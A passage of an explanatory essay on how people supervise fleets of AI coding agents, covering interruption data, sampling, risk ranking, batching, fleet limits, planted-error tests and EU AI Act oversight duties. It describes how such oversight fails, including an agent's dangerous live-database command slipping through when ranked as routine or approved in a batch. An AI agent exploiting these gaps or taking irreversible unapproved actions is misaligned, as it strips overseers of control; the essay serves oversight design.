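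Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.) These results make sense if people stop approving each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. That approach takes less attention because the user doesn't have to respond to every harmless action.

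The data do not show that experienced users catch more errors. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt, so the interruption rate may rise simply because users approve fewer steps individually. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings.

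Most of these sessions also had someone nearby. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. An engineer has to be at the keyboard to interrupt the billing agent as its command appears. Anthropic has made auto mode the default, so people now probably approve even fewer actions themselves.

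### Spending attention where it matters

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a question of where to direct limited attention. A company can review a sample of the work, rank it by risk, group similar questions or run fewer agents, but each choice leaves a different gap.

**Sampling.** Suppose three of the 50 migrations contain a serious fault and the engineer carefully reads ten chosen at random. The sample has about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. If the engineer notices 57% of the faults in the code they read, as the advanced programmers did, they have about a 31% chance of catching at least one. Sampled reviews, like sampled logs, will often miss a rare disaster. But an engineer who finds a fault in one migration knows what to look for in the other 49.

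**Ranking by risk.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. In the queueing model with 50 agents, a rare urgent request that goes to the front waits about 2 minutes instead of 78, while the rest wait slightly longer. However, the engineer never sees a dangerous action that the system ranks as routine. Ranking actions by facts, such as whether the command reaches the live database, is safer than ranking them by how alarming the agent's description sounds.

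An engineer can save time by answering similar questions in a batch. If it takes one minute to recall the situation and one to decide, four questions take 8 minutes separately but 5 minutes together. However, with one batch an hour, agents wait half an hour on average before anyone looks at their questions. The engineer might also miss an important difference between similar requests. In a list of 50 requests to add a column, the engineer could easily approve the shipping agent's change to the live database along with 49 changes to test copies.

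**Limiting the fleet.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. In the queueing model, cutting the fleet from 50 agents to 20 barely reduces the work completed, because the other 30 would only have lengthened the queue. Cutting it from 20 to eight reduces the work by about a third but shortens the average wait from 18 minutes to about 2. With a limit of eight agents per supervisor, the retailer would need seven supervisors to run all 50 agents at once, or one supervisor working for about a week of nights to run them in groups.

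Limiting the fleet's size makes the work slower, and speed is often the reason for having a fleet. It also helps only if the supervisor uses the extra time to look for problems that no agent has reported. A supervisor who only waits for questions will miss an unreported mistake whether the fleet has eight agents or 50.

The company can measure how well its reviewers do by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests. The test uses some of the reviewers' limited attention, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches the live shop. But without the test, the company would not know whether its reviewers catch 90% of errors or 10%.

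Ranking seems the best place for the retailer to start, because a few facts separate the most damaging actions from the rest. It could then group routine questions about test databases and review a sample of the finished migrations in full. If agents still wait a long time for answers, the retailer should start fewer the next night.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

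The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. A fleet that moves a retailer's software to a new framework probably falls outside these categories, even if it could do a lot of damage. If the retailer used similar agents to reject job applicants, the duty would probably apply.

These requirements are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

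The Act does not say how many agents one person may supervise, so a company will have to justify its own number, which may be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people can't easily oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency stop or a rollback may fail once an agent has taken an irreversible action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that human involvement means little unless the person can independently see what the system is doing.

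Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with the shortcuts developers already use. A company could name a supervisor, give that person a stop button and still have nobody who would notice the 2:14 command. Records of waiting times, workloads and how many planted errors the supervisor caught would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a name on a form. *Regulating AI Agents* also warns that such oversight may cost enough to undermine the main benefit of agents, their ability to work on their own.
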